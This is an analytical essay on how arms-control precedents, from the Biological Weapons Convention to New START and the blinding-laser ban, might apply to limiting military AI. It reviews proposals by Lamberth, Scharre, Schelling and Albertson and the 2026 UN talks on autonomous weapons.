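The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. An outsider would have to know a good deal about the laboratory's work to judge whether its stock is justified, and the convention provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat,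 and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless list the biological ban among the successful ones. This is generous, though most members seem to have complied. Of these precedents, the biological ban is the closest to a ban on some kind of military AI, because fermenters and computers are both ordinary civilian equipment, and whether there is a violation depends on what the owner does with them.

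### Lines that both sides can recognise

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends on how much states want it and whether they can make it work. States want it more when a weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less when the weapon is very useful. Making it work requires a clear rule, armed forces that can obey it, some way to see whether others are obeying it, and as few parties as possible whose participation is essential.

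They particularly stress clarity. In wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both limited their bombing to military targets. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only military targets would have a similar weakness, since one error in target recognition could look like a decision to abandon the rule.

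The American-Soviet nuclear treaties are an exception, because they had very complicated rules and still worked for long periods. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the treaties worked because they had only two parties and governed what each side built in peacetime, not what it did in battle.

A ban on all military AI would fail the test of clarity immediately, since nobody agrees on what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They think states could restrict particular uses instead, and mention nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cyber security as areas that researchers have begun to examine. Their more specific suggestions vary a lot in how practical they are:

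- **Small armed drones.** If governments feared swarms of drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Inspectors would not need to read any software.
- **Uncrewed ships.** Governments could agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships, and how an armed one should signal before using force. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.
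- **Nuclear command.** States could restrict the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons, but Lamberth and Scharre concede that an adversary would probably be unable to observe whether they had done so.

The drone ban draws the clearest line but is the least likely to be adopted, now that Russia and Ukraine build such drones by the million. By Lamberth and Scharre's own reasoning, armies rarely give up a weapon that useful. The rules for ships look much more achievable. Other crews could see whether a vessel kept its distance without knowing what program was steering it, though its owner could change that behaviour with a software update. Such rules would limit only accidents and misunderstandings, not the number or power of the ships.

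Negotiators could also define a weapon by its intended use, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. That ban covers lasers of any power that are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so soldiers may still use lasers to measure distance. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success and note that states avoided having to predict how the technology would develop. A similar rule for AI might forbid software designed to select people as targets. The laser ban suggests that such a rule could be drafted, but it gives less reason to expect states to agree to one, because blinding lasers were never central to how armies fight, while target recognition is becoming central in Ukraine.

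### Schelling's complaint about numbers

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, made some of the sharpest criticisms of counting. His work on deterrence shaped the first nuclear agreements, but in a Foreign Affairs essay in the winter of 1985–86 he complained about "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, quotes the essay at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013).

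Schelling thought most negotiations on offensive weapons had been "mostly mindless", because nobody had a theory of what the negotiations were for. People assumed that fewer weapons were better and seldom gave a convincing reason. He thought limits should leave each side with weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, but could not destroy the other side's forces in a surprise attack.

A warhead total can easily leave out how the warheads are distributed among missiles. Under a ceiling of 1,000 warheads, 100 silo missiles with ten warheads each count the same as 1,000 silo missiles with one each. The first force is a more tempting target because an enemy who destroys one silo destroys ten warheads instead of one.

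Schelling did not object to all numerical limits. He called the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which capped interceptors, the "end point of successful arms control". He admired it because it left both countries open to retaliation and so gave each a reason for caution. The cap was useful because the negotiators knew what they wanted it to achieve. START I, which the two governments signed five years after the essay, partly met his complaint by halving the Soviet heavy missile force and counting bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

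In military AI, this would mean deciding which uses are dangerous before looking for a unit. A program used to warn a president of incoming missiles could help start a nuclear war, while one that schedules truck repairs almost certainly could not. A count of models, chips or installations might give the two equal weight.

However, rival governments may not agree on what is dangerous. Even Schelling did not always put stability first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) describes a memo that Schelling wrote during the Berlin crisis of 1961, which President Kennedy read. In it, Schelling recommended planning to use nuclear weapons for demonstration and bargaining, to make Soviet leaders fear a wider war. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book on how arms control could make such a war less likely. If one theorist could pursue both aims, Washington and Beijing are unlikely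 to agree quickly on what is dangerous.

Krepon agreed with much of Schelling's criticism but thought numbers still mattered. They show whether a country's nuclear policy is standing still or becoming more dangerous or safer. Other states also use them to judge whether Washington and Moscow are serious about disarmament, which helps hold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

### Counting without a ceiling

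Another option is to keep counting without a cap. Michael Albertson, deputy director of a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed this for the United States and Russia soon after New START expired.

Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, began with a short list of measures for the following six months. The two governments would keep notifying each other of missile launches, promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other sensors, send some of the old notifications about missile production and movements, and exchange data twice a year.

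A month later, Albertson (2026) outlined a full treaty in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. He writes that limits on the central totals are either "wholly unnecessary" or could safely be set higher than New START's. He expects them to be the main obstacle in any negotiation, and the United States may want more weapons as China's arsenal grows. The treaty would consist mainly of data exchanges, notifications, inspections and regular meetings. It would aim to stop each side from wasting money, or worse, because it had misjudged the other. It would be nearly the reverse of the Moscow Treaty, which set a ceiling but had no inspections of its own.

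Albertson's proposal goes further than New START in one respect, because each side would share data on all its nuclear warheads and let inspectors visit the places where it stores them. Russia refused to open its bomber weapon bunkers during the New START talks. It might be more willing to admit inspectors if no limit depended on what they found, but it might equally object to showing a rival where its spare warheads are.

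The two governments would still need units and counting rules. An inspector cannot say that a declaration of 4,000 warheads is wrong unless both sides agree on whether to count warheads awaiting dismantlement. But mistakes would matter much less. The argument over 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk was bitter because each one counted against a Soviet limit. Without a limit, the Soviet Union could have declared them all and explained the mix in a footnote.

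Albertson writes only about nuclear weapons, but his approach could suit AI, where most of the available units are too crude for a cap. The approach also makes the sceptic's second premise easier to test, because a unit that isn't good enough for a cap can still be useful for a declaration. Governments could declare large armed uncrewed aircraft and ships, register large clusters of advanced chips, and announce their biggest training runs in advance, as Daley suggests. All of these matter to some degree, so the premise is too strong, though it does hold for small drones, copied models and software that an army can install overnight.

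### What governments are trying now

The measures that governments are pursuing contain no numbers. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures to check compliance with this rule of conduct, and the statement does not define control. If an AI system indicates that an attack is under way and recommends a response, a president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation. The rule would formally have been kept because a human made the decision, even though the president may have had no practical way to check the system's assessment. The statement is still useful because each government has publicly accepted it as a standard and would find it awkward to announce the opposite.

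The United States and China are also setting up the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Such a channel might have helped that spring, when a false AI-generated intelligence report caused alarm about China, because American officials could have asked Beijing directly. But notification works best when the other side can check it. American satellites will see a missile launch that Russia announces, but if a Chinese laboratory loses control of a cyber tool, nobody outside may know unless China reports it, and China may not know where the tool has gone.

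In the third and much larger effort, governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

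The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that it open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take.

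The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could also block a protocol in 2028. Campaigners called the result "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

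If the talks succeed, they will probably produce a mixture of bans and restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, expects the next two years to clarify which weapons the law of war already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Such rules would require definitions but no counting. The experts would have to say how unpredictable a weapon must be before it is illegal, and whether a person who approves targets in a few seconds is really choosing them.

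Violations would also be hard to recognise. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons "are defined by what they do rather than what they look like". It adds that public information does not always show how far a human was involved in a particular attack. Investigators who recovered a wrecked drone might find its computer and software but still not know whether a pilot had approved its last strike.

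Lamberth and Scharre think the legal form of an agreement matters less than campaigners suppose. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the law of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that states mostly complied when their enemies did, that treaties helped them coordinate, and that one-sided restraint was rare. On that evidence, a non-binding accord in 2028 could still do some good. But soldiers can return restraint only if they can see it, and troops under drone attack usually cannot tell whether a person or a program targeted them.
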